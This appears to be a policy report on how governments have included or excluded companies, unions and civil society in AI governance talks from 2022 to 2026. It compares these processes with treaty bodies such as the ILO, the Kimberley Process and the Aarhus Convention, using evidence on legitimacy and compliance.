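| Process | Who decided | Who could speak | Who had no access | Result |
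|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2022–2024 | Governments, above all the United States and the European Commission | Accredited companies and civil society groups, in plenary meetings and in writing | The same groups, to the drafting sessions | A binding treaty, not in force by October 2026 |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Governments, with the host in charge | Companies, researchers and campaigners whom the host admitted | Most of civil society at Bletchley Park, and all of it on the leaders' day in New Delhi | Non-binding declarations and company pledges |
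| UN Scientific Panel, from 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the members, who write the reports | 40 experts, as individuals | Organizations as such | A preliminary report in July 2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nobody took binding decisions; two ambassadors wrote the summary | Governments and accredited organizations | Private individuals | An 18-page summary |
| US-China talks, autumn 2026 | The two governments | The two governments | Other states and all outsiders | A planned dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and some spoken commitments |

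### How the Council of Europe closed its drafting group

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty. Only member states could make decisions, but companies, academics and campaigners joined the committee's working groups. In 2022 the Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over to negotiate the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* lists companies and civil society observers among those entitled to take part.

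In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential parties to the treaty should draft it. The United States had no vote on the committee because it is not a member state. Accounts differ on whether the committee agreed. The International Chamber of Commerce attended as an observer, and its report *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records that Canada and the United Kingdom supported the proposal but that members never formally approved it. The minutes then presented it as approved. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a report by the news site Euractiv, based on anonymous sources, that the secretariat did this under American pressure.

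Six observers, including AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, had asked to join the drafting group or at least watch it, and the members settled the question in January 2023. The Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023), the official minutes, records that four member states supported letting outsiders follow the drafting more closely. But according to ICC, when Britain and the EU suggested keeping the existing decision, the other countries agreed.

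Only participants that might later be bound by the Council of Europe's AI treaty could help draft it. The United States and Canada could therefore take part, though they had no vote on the committee, while the Council of Europe's own conference of non-governmental organizations could not. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) describes a July 2023 letter in which campaign groups regretted their own exclusion and that of other Council of Europe bodies.

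### Governments' reasons

*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, reports that officials gave two main reasons for the states-only group. They wanted to work quickly, and they wanted to speak more candidly because information about countries' positions had been leaking.

The committee's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, also argued that outsiders had already contributed a great deal between 2019 and 2021, and that openness did not require admitting everybody to every discussion. He proposed a procedure to keep them involved:

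1. The full committee would meet before each drafting session, and observers could propose wording there.
2. Within a few days of the session, everyone would receive the new text and the reasons for the changes.
3. Observers could comment on it in writing, and again at the next full meeting.

The argument about speed was weak. European Commission officials had deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation did not begin until spring 2023. As of January 2023, the committee was due to finish that September, but it finished in March 2024. Admitting the groups as silent observers, the least they had asked for, would hardly have added much to the delay.

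The argument about candour is harder to answer, but governments could have asked observers to keep the discussions confidential, as the Kimberley Process does, instead of shutting them out. *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), by members of one of the excluded groups, points out that the Council of Europe had recently let civil society help modernize its privacy convention.

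The chair's procedure also worked less well than it sounded. Hoxtell reports that the schedule left observers little time to comment properly. The drafting group's documents were classified, so observers could not easily consult their own members about them. Campaigners often repeated their written comments in the full meetings to make sure governments had noticed them.

### What observers won and lost

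Campaigners still influenced the text. Hoxtell credits them with Article 16's requirement to assess how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and with language on environmental assessments in the official commentary. They also secured wording saying that national security work, which the treaty exempts, should be consistent with international human rights law.

They lost the two biggest disputes, although one of the two dominant negotiators was on their side in each. In the first, the EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Under the final text, each state decides how to deal with other companies and must declare its choice when it ratifies.

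The second dispute was over whether the treaty should cover national security. American officials wanted it to, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits. The Commission had no mandate from EU governments to negotiate on the subject, and the United States gave way.

The EU did not win the first dispute and the United States did not win the second, although both were in the drafting group. Observers therefore probably would not have changed either result by watching. Giving them a vote might have, if a consensus rule had let them block the exemptions, but then the United States or the EU would probably not have signed.

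Companies, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, had the same formal status as campaigners, but exclusion mattered much less to them because most governments already shared their main aims. These were high-level principles, consistency with existing rules and no new direct duties. Companies' attendance fell noticeably after the July 2023 draft showed that they had little to worry about.

The treaty opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed on the first day. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 20 states and the EU as signatories. Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, so nobody can yet judge whether states comply. Some signatories have already chosen how to cover companies.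 The EU will apply the treaty to them through its AI Act, Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, and Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures".

### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have also met at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The host decides whom to admit and leads the work on a declaration, which other governments can choose whether to sign. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to sign the one in Paris.

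Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that each summit host has treated outsiders differently. Few civil society groups took part at Bletchley Park. France included outsiders in a steering committee and working groups but restricted access to the main summit. India went further by creating working groups and expert groups, putting civil society sessions on the main programme and letting the public in.

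But civil society could not attend on the day the Indian prime minister spoke to heads of state and company chiefs. More than 90 countries, again including the United States and China, signed the New Delhi declaration. It endorses cooperation with groups outside government, but Hickok and colleagues found that the discussions among academics and campaigners had little connection to the decisions. They had run an event there for more than 400 people, so they had been treated fairly well themselves.

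The summits have no permanent secretariat and no common rules, so a group that obtains access from one host has to start again with the next. On the access index of Tallberg and colleagues, the standing right to speak at the UN's Economic and Social Council scored 5. If officials granted the same right for a single meeting, it would score:

(3 + 2) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the one after, though Hickok and colleagues noted in April 2026 that nobody had confirmed this.

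### Whether anyone tracks the promises

According to Hickok and colleagues, governments have no system for checking from one summit to the next whether they kept their promises. The New Delhi declaration did not create one. Many of the promises are also too vague to assess, since almost any policy could count as supporting inclusive AI.

Some company promises are more specific. In Seoul, 16 AI companies pledged to publish, before the Paris summit, how they would assess and limit severe risks from their most advanced models. Several missed the deadline, and anyone could see which ones because the pledge had a date and required a public document.

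The best published assessment covers a related set of promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023 rather than at a summit. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored 16 companies on eight commitments in their 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average company earned a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI did best, with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers used only public information, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would lose points. The scores therefore measure visible compliance, and actual compliance may be better or worse.

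The OECD (2026) also runs a reporting framework under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies started in 2023. Developers use the framework to report on their own practices, much as governments report to the ILO, but no equivalent of the ILO's Committee of Experts reviews the developers' reports.

Outsiders could score governments themselves. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has for many years graded G7 members on how far they kept their summit promises. It didn't need a formal seat to do this, but it does need governments to make promises clear enough to grade.

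### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI by consensus. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses the evidence on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. Its 40 members serve as individuals. The secretary-general chose the candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

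The panel gives scientists a guaranteed role, which no campaign group or union has in any of these processes. But its members are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. They cannot inspect laboratories, and unlike the Aarhus Convention's Compliance Committee, they cannot examine complaints against governments.

The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, meets annually. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations outside national governments. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants. The most important absence was the United States, home to most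 of the leading AI companies.

Organizations outside government had fairly generous speaking rights. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, non-governmental organizations, universities and companies could attend with accreditation, but private individuals could not. The United Nations invited both these organizations and governments to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote address during the high-level governmental part of the meeting (APC, 2026).

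They also supplied much of the preparatory material. The organizers received more than 1,500 contributions in the six months before the meeting, according to *Participation Doesn't End When the Room Closes* (Mosquera, 2026), an account by an Ecuadorian campaigner who spoke on one of the panels. Civil society sent the largest share of the written submissions, and more than half came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

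But there was little for anyone to decide. The outcome was a summary that the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, the need to protect human rights and especially children, and the need for international cooperation.

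Even this mild summary may overstate the agreement. The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights in the statements by Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes most developing countries, though the EU, Australia and Uruguay did mention them. Whoever writes the summary therefore has some influence over what governments appear to have agreed to.

Aneja and Gupta argue that the UN can bring people together and lend weight to civil society's concerns, but has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. That fairly describes the first meeting. The second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation expects the meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, to work towards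 common understandings on priority areas. It also warns that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes agreement harder.

### What civil society asked for and what it got

On 16 April 2026, 32 organizations wrote to the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting. Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces their letter. They did not ask for a vote. Their main requests were:

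- a civil society liaison to support the co-chairs, perhaps including help with the summary;
- at least half of the session time for speakers from outside government, in a format that let them and governments answer each other;
- background documents at least seven working days in advance;
- published reports explaining how the organizers had dealt with each contribution;
- money and visa help for groups from poorer countries, and protection against reprisals.

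The fourth request would probably have been the most useful. Without such a report, a group that sends in a proposal cannot tell whether anybody considered it, and the organizers can count every submission as evidence of inclusion.

Five civil society coalitions published their assessment on 31 July in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs for bringing different groups in and wanted the online and regional consultations to continue, but they reported few opportunities for direct exchange between governments and others. This is roughly the problem the April letter was meant to prevent. According to the United Nations, governments and other participants spoke from a list they had joined in advance, which makes it hard for speakers to respond to one another. Mosquera found the best exchanges in side events.

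The coalitions also thought women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. They asked the organizers to confirm speakers explicitly and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, which suggests that some had learned of changes late. They also repeated requests from the April letter almost exactly, including help with visas and a way for people who could not travel or take the floor to contribute.

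Campaigners wanted the co-chairs' summary to call for bans or moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, including biometric mass surveillance and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. None of the four areas of agreement contains a ban. The summary does emphasize human rights, the protection of children and the involvement of groups outside government, which campaigners had also wanted, but so had many governments. Civil society could speak in Geneva, but the evidence does not show that this changed what governments were willing to accept.

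### Unions

Unions objected to their position from the start. Just before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organizations signed an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. The Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, had coordinated the letter with two campaign groups. The signatories complained that the summit was a closed event that focused on speculative dangers from advanced systems and marginalized the workers and communities AI was already affecting. They wanted a wider range of people to help make the rules.

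Trade unions later received speaking slots, but no guaranteed role. Christy Hoffman, general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, addressed the Paris summit and argued that AI would increase inequality unless workers had a voice. Hoffman spoke because the French hosts had made room on the programme, and the next host did not have to do the same.

The UN has no separate category for unions either. It divides participants in its Dialogue into governments, the private sector, civil society, academia and the technical community. Employers therefore have their own category, while a union federation representing millions of workers counts as one of hundreds of civil society organizations. None of the large union federations signed the April letter. Most of its signatories were digital rights, media and development groups. In July the five coalitions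 listed workers among the people whose organizations needed better access.

Unions have less reason than campaigners to concentrate on these forums, because they can vote at the ILO. But the ILO deals with working conditions, and governments are unlikely to negotiate limits on the development of dangerous systems there. If they negotiate such limits elsewhere, the unions' ILO votes will not apply.

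### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have also begun to discuss AI directly with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen.

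The US and Chinese governments described the results differently. Trump said the two sides agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not explain what they were, while the Chinese account stressed human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The written statements contained no such commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

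Neither account describes a role for companies, unions, scientists or campaigners. The case for closed talks is strongest here, because rivals discussing military systems would reveal very little in front of observers. But closed talks also prevent outsiders from monitoring the result. Campaigners could accuse Zimbabwe of breaking the Kimberley Process's rules because those rules were public, but they cannot accuse either government of breaching a guardrail that neither has defined.

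### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes for a broader agreement in 2027, when it will chair the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must stay in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

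Burnham addressed the proposal to governments, so the negotiators would presumably be the G20's members (19 countries, the EU and the African Union). The United States and China would then negotiate alongside the EU and India. This format would leave out most of the 163 countries that sent delegations to Geneva, unless Britain invites others to join.

The G20 has traditionally had separate advisory groups for unions (the Labour 20), business (the Business 20) and civil society (the Civil 20). They send recommendations to the leaders but do not negotiate, and each presidency decides how seriously to take them. Britain could give them a larger role, for example by letting them comment on drafts.

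The choice would also matter within Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. If the bill then follows the compact, governments could already have settled some of the questions that British unions and campaigners, who had no part in the G20 talks, expected to argue about in Parliament.

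## What the cases share and what studies across organizations find

Six treaties and schemes have records long enough to compare. The AI talks since 2023 have produced no treaty in force, so they are not in the table.

| Body | Strongest role for outsiders | Decision rule | What reveals a breach | What a breach costs | Best evidence on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Vote for unions and employers | Two thirds of votes cast; binds only states that ratify | Governments' reports, unions' complaints | Published criticism; in three cases, a call for measures by other members | Small gains in practice after reports on complaints |
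| Kimberley Process | Seat without a vote for industry and civil society | Consensus of governments | Trade figures, agreed visits, campaigners' evidence | Loss of the legal diamond market | Less fighting in diamond areas, by an uncertain amount |
| Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) | Share in decisions for companies and civil society | Consensus of the board | Published accounts, periodic assessments | A lower score or suspension | More published data; mixed results on perceived corruption |
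| Aarhus Convention | Complaint right for anyone | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote of the parties | Complaints from the public | A published finding; rarely, suspended privileges | Some progress after fewer than 41 percent of rulings on access to courts |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Consultation for industry, attendance for approved groups | Vote of states | Company declarations, inspections | Whatever the members agree | All declared stockpiles destroyed, but attacks in Syria after it joined |
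| Tobacco convention | Seat without a vote for health groups, none for the industry | Consensus if possible | Governments' reports | No set penalty | Average party followed 16 percent of the advice on keeping the industry out |

Governments shared decisions with outsiders only where a breach has minor consequences. States can decline to ratify an ILO convention, and they can leave the EITI. Where a state could lose access to a market over a breach, or inspectors could enter a factory, governments kept the votes to themselves. The tobacco convention fits this pattern least well, because it has no set penalty and still gives outsiders no vote.

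Outsiders have also revealed breaches that governments would not report, and the public has made almost all the complaints to the Aarhus committee. The main exception is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors check factories without waiting for a complaint, but even there Syrian rescue workers supplied evidence of attacks.

Governments willing to silence their critics have usually been able to ignore these bodies or leave them. Azerbaijan and Burkina Faso left the EITI, and Belarus left the Aarhus Convention. The Kimberley Process fits this pattern least, because the Republic of Congo accepted another review after its removal, presumably to regain its legal market for diamonds. But diamond smuggling from Venezuela continued, so even a trade penalty works only on governments that want to export legally.

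Six cases cannot establish what caused these patterns. They are also unusual, because most international bodies never gave outsiders a role worth studying. Surveys and larger datasets avoid some of these problems, but they measure different things.

### What the public thinks of open negotiations

The most direct way to test whether outsiders make a negotiation look more legitimate is to tell some people that civil society took part and others that it did not. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, ran three such experiments on climate negotiations, with participants recruited online from several countries. In the first, people preferred negotiations that involved civil society, favouring environmental groups and scientific institutions but not businesses.

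The other two experiments described a change. Legitimacy fell when participants learned that negotiators had excluded civil society, and rose when they learned that negotiators had added it. These changes had a stronger effect than existing arrangements did. A body that withdraws a role from outsiders may therefore lose more legitimacy with the public than one that never offered it. The finding also suggests that some of the gain from admitting outsiders could fade once people are used to their presence.

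*More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (Gampfer 2013), a summary for policymakers, suggested that governments could use civil society involvement to increase support for ambitious climate policies where they are unpopular. This goes beyond the experimental evidence, because people may think a negotiation is fairer without being more willing to pay a higher fuel tax that results from it.

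The public's preference for scientists over businesses is awkward for treaties that depend on companies' technical knowledge. Chemical companies helped make factory inspections workable, but the public would probably have given governments little credit for consulting them.

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a larger experiment that tested more features of international bodies. It surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Respondents rated their confidence, from 0 to 10, in the UN's work on conflict, the UN's work on climate change and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Before each rating, they read one sentence about the organization, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read nothing.

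The table shows how much higher the average rating was than in the control group. An asterisk marks differences that chance would produce less than one time in twenty.

| What respondents read | All three | IMF | UN on conflict | UN on climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It meets in public | 0.43* | 0.53* | 0.35* | 0.07 |
| It responds on time | 0.46* | 0.46* | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26* | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
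| It strengthens democracy in the countries concerned | 0.53* | 0.58* | 0.47* | 0.22 |
| It is effective | 0.37* | 0.38* | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| It benefits everyone equally | 0.38* | 0.34* | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The average gain would be 0.4 if four people in ten raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. Dellmuth and colleagues think the real effect could be larger, because people outside an experiment hear about an organization repeatedly. It could also be smaller, because the respondents gave their ratings immediately after reading the sentence, and few people hear anything about how the IMF holds its meetings.

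The sentence on public meetings is the closest of the six to the question of outsiders' roles, but it describes the weakest role, attendance. The experiment did not mention seats for campaigners or unions, which may be why it seems to contradict Bernauer and Gampfer on climate. Another possible reason is that it took place less than a year after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, when many people already had a view of the UN's climate work. The climate estimate for public meetings is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about −0.24 to 0.38, so the effect could be as large as the one for conflict.

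This experiment also can't show whether the gain lasts when people learn about results, because each respondent read about either an organization's procedure or its results, not both. Learning that an organization is effective raised confidence about as much as learning that it meets in public, so people care about both. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that a democratic procedure might stop raising confidence if the organization fails to solve problems. The Kimberley Process lost standing in roughly this way with the campaigners who left it, even though they had kept their seats until then.

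Outsiders can also lower a body's legitimacy by criticizing it. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from national governments and civil society groups changed people's views of five international organizations more than messages from the organizations themselves did. A government that admits campaigners to improve a body's image therefore takes a risk, because the public will listen if the campaigners later say the body is failing.

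### From legitimacy to compliance

These gains would matter more for an agreement's success if legitimacy later made states comply. The argument is that people become more willing to accept a body's decisions, including some they dislike, when they learn that it consulted groups they trust. A government that breaks the rules would then face more criticism at home, and one that follows a burdensome rule would face less. Governments that care about this criticism would comply more often.

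The survey experiments test only part of the first step, because they measure what people think of a body, not whether they accept a particular decision. Research on domestic law, including Tom Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law*, supports the idea that people more readily accept rules from authorities they consider fair. But while drivers can choose to obey a speed limit, citizens who respect a treaty have to persuade their government to obey it, which is much harder where the government controls the press and the courts.

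Legitimacy could also improve compliance without involving the public, if ministers and officials come to see a body's requests as proper and stop arguing over each one. International organizations have few other means of persuasion. Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, gives this as one reason why accountability should improve compliance, but quotes the political scientist Ian Hurd's remark that scholars commonly assume the link between legitimacy and compliance. Lall's statistics do not measure what anyone believes about the organizations.

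No study in this or earlier sections traces the full sequence from a seat for outsiders to greater legitimacy to a change in a state's conduct. Doing so would require surveys in several countries before and after a body admitted outsiders, followed by years of data on compliance. Even then, the direction of causation would be hard to establish, because a body that gets results also gains legitimacy.

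The EITI and the Kimberley Process have both won praise, but there is no clear evidence that either has made states behave better. Legitimacy may have helped both bodies survive, which has some value but doesn't show that states comply with their rules.

### Environmental groups and stronger commitments

Outsiders might also persuade governments to promise more. *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* compares states' commitments under environmental agreements from 1946 to 1998. States accepted stronger commitments when environmental groups had more access to the official talks and when more groups took an active part.

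Counting the groups is less simple than it sounds, because some barely took part. The study weights them by their access:

number of groups = 1 / (sum of each group's squared share of total access)

If three groups have access scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, their shares of the total are about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and the formula counts them as 2.58 groups. Three groups with equal scores count as three, whether each score is 0.5 or 1.5, so the study needs a separate measure of how much access they had. The effect of access also depended on the number of groups, but not in the way the researchers had predicted.

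The researchers did not claim that the groups caused the stronger commitments, with good reason. States often keep groups out of negotiations that are important to them, so openness may partly indicate that the subject was easy. Ambitious talks may also attract more groups, a possibility the researchers tried to allow for in a separate analysis. Their data recorded how many groups took part better than how well they took part. They also measured what states promised, not what states did afterwards.

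A few governments put campaigners or business representatives on their own delegations. Vanuatu, a small Pacific island state, has appointed specialists in environmental law from non-governmental organizations to its delegation at climate talks. Members of a national delegation can sit in rooms closed to observers. But this does not give them a formal seat, since the government chooses them, can replace them, and may expect them to defend its position.

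The results of *A closer look at the information provision rationale* (Böhmelt, 2012), which studied delegations to UN climate talks from 1995 to 2004, did not support the common assumption among researchers that governments include outsiders for their expertise. If governments wanted information, outsiders should be more common on delegations from states with weak civil services, from states with more at stake and from democracies, which need to know what voters want. In *Civil society participation in global governance*, Böhmelt, Koubi and Bernauer argue instead that states include outsiders partly because other states do.

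This is consistent with the finding by Tallberg and colleagues that international bodies open their monitoring more than their decisions because they need information about violations. A government can usually learn its own country's position without a campaigner on its delegation, but an international secretariat finds it much harder to learn whether a government is telling the truth.

Because governments choose whom to admit, it is also difficult to tell whether delegates from outside government change climate policy. Böhmelt (2013), in *Civil society lobbying and countries' climate change policies*, points out that earlier studies had treated the states that admit such delegates as a random group. A government that already plans to cut emissions has less to fear from an environmentalist on its delegation. The problem might be smaller where governments admit outside delegates because other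 governments do, but only if governments that copy each other do not also resemble each other.

### Partnerships, complaints and performance

Lall asked more broadly why some international institutions perform better than others, using data on 54 of them, including UN agencies, development banks and health funds. Lall measured performance by the ratings that donor governments such as Britain, Sweden and Australia gave the institutions for things like achieving results and managing money.

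Lall argues that the main threat to an institution's performance is member states using it for their own narrow purposes. Partners such as campaign groups, companies and local organizations can help its staff resist this. The Global Fund, which pays for treatment of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has support groups that lobby donor governments on its behalf. Lall credits them with helping to keep political interference out of its funding decisions.

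The figures fit this account. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between institutions) in the number and depth of partnerships was associated with a rise in independence in practice from the middle of the ranking to the 78th percentile. A similar increase in independence was associated with a rise in performance from the middle to the 74th percentile. Independence guaranteed in the institution's formal rules made almost no difference.

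These partnerships are not formal seats, and an institution can be well run even when states break their promises. The ratings also come mostly from rich democracies, which may rate institutions more highly when they work with the kinds of groups those democracies fund.

Lall also measured rights that are closer to formal seats. Lall gave institutions up to five points for letting outsiders into their decision-making and up to five for having a procedure to handle complaints from people they have harmed. The table shows the change in performance rating associated with each extra point. The first column controls for the institution's independence, size and other differences. For the second, Lall also tried to rule out the possibility that institutions that perform well are more willing to open up.

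| Right | Change per point | Change per point, allowing for reverse causation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | 0.118* | 0.263* |
| Complaints from people harmed | 0.123* | 0.344* |
| Participation in decisions | 0.136 | 0.613* |

In the first column, the estimate for participation is slightly larger than the one for complaints but less certain, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to 0.30, so the column doesn't show that complaints work and participation does not. In the second column, participation has by far the largest effect, but this result depends on the strong assumption that partnerships affect performance only through independence and these rights. If partners also help directly, for instance by delivering food or vaccines well, the estimate for participation includes some of the effect of their work.

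The complaints concern the conduct of an institution rather than a state. The best-known procedure, the World Bank's Inspection Panel, came out of a campaign against a dam on India's Narmada River that had broken the Bank's social and environmental rules. In the early 1990s, American campaign groups persuaded Congress to threaten the Bank's funding, and the Bank agreed to create the panel and give the public access to its documents. As with conflict diamonds, campaigners won their formal role through outside pressure.

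In a separate analysis of more than 20,000 projects by 12 development agencies, Lall and two co-authors found that access-to-information policies were associated with better projects only where people could appeal refusals to an independent body. The appeals improved the disputed projects, and staff seemed to prepare later projects more carefully because someone might ask about them.

Research on monitoring provides evidence about states' own conduct. Ma's ILO study linked union complaints to small improvements in practice, and Ma sees the same pattern in studies of other bodies. Researchers often found changes in behaviour where outsiders could contribute, as in the UN's regular reviews of each country's human rights record. They mostly found changes in laws and institutions where monitors gathered their own information, as in the World Bank's discontinued *Doing Business* reports on business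 regulation.

Ma also counts the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, as open to outsiders. A bad assessment from the task force can make foreign banks wary of a country, and this financial pressure might explain the changes better than the outsiders do. Comparisons between bodies cannot separate the effect of the pressure from the effect of the outsiders.

### How good the evidence is for each role

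The ratings below concern whether a role makes states keep their commitments. "Absent" means that no study isolates the role's effect, so the role may still have one.

| Role | Evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | Absent | ILO votes changed what treaties contain, but no study compares compliance with similar treaties that only governments wrote. |
| Seat without a vote | Weak | Observers helped to win inspections in the Kimberley Process, and more access went with stronger environmental commitments. Neither result shows that states complied because of a seat. |
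| Complaint right | Strong for changing laws, weak for changing practice | A complaint led the EU to amend its law on access to courts. Ma's gains in practice are small, and recovery from unusually bad years could explain some of them. |
| Right to nominate committee members | Absent | Environmental groups can nominate members of the Aarhus committee, but nobody has compared it with a similar committee that governments alone nominate. |
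| Monitoring | Weak | Campaigners exposed breaches in several countries, but trade penalties, foreign pressure and the end of wars are hard to separate from their work. |
| Attendance | Absent | Public meetings raised confidence in the IMF and in the UN's work on conflict, but the experiment did not measure compliance. |

The strong rating for complaints rests mainly on the EU's response, and would not hold for a government like that of Belarus.

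## Designing participation in an AI safety agreement

An agreement to limit advanced AI would face conditions that most of the earlier bodies did not. Only a few states and companies can build the most capable systems, so the United States and China would matter far more to it than any two countries matter to the International Labour Organization (ILO). Much of the evidence about compliance would be trade or military secrets. Outsiders might not detect a breach, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Harm could also occur before a complaint was resolved. A developer could finish a forbidden training run in weeks, whereas the ILO takes years to resolve a typical union complaint.

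Closed talks suit an AI safety agreement because there are few important players and much secrecy. But relying on governments alone to notice and report problems is dangerous, because breaches may be hidden and harm may come early. Outsiders therefore have a stronger claim to a role in monitoring and reporting than to a seat in the talks.

### The case for leaving the talks to governments

The arms control treaties that required the most of great powers were negotiated in closed talks. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent negotiation, required each side to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. None of the bodies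 that gave outsiders a vote or a guaranteed seat has required a comparable sacrifice from a great power.

Small groups can also move quickly once their leaders want a deal. In July 1963, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Nearly five years of earlier negotiations had failed to produce a treaty.

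The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was in the Council of Europe's talks on AI and human rights. American and Chinese negotiators might have to discuss where their chips are, how much their models could help someone build a weapon, and how each side learned what it knows about the other. They would not do this in front of campaigners, and a leak could help terrorists as well as rivals. A deal might also depend on a concession in another field, such as export controls on chips, which a leader could offer in private but might have to withdraw if it became public.

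Governments would also have to enforce the agreement by policing their own developers, paying for inspections and perhaps imposing sanctions. Voters can remove at least some of these governments if the agreement goes wrong.

These are good reasons to negotiate the central limits in private, but weaker reasons to exclude outsiders from later stages such as verification. States could count missile silos by satellite, but they cannot count AI training runs that way. Two governments with secret AI projects might also prefer not to inspect each other too closely.

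### What treaty proposals offer outsiders

Most published proposals would regulate AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. These proposals include outsiders mainly as technical staff. Accredited private firms might audit a developer's security and management, while public auditors with security clearance would examine the inner workings of its models.

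Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, decide whether a model is too dangerous to develop further. They would also have governments give citizens a way to report harm from AI. They don't describe a vote for unions or campaign groups. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that many kinds of organization take part in existing AI forums too, but states still set the agenda, negotiate and carry out the results.

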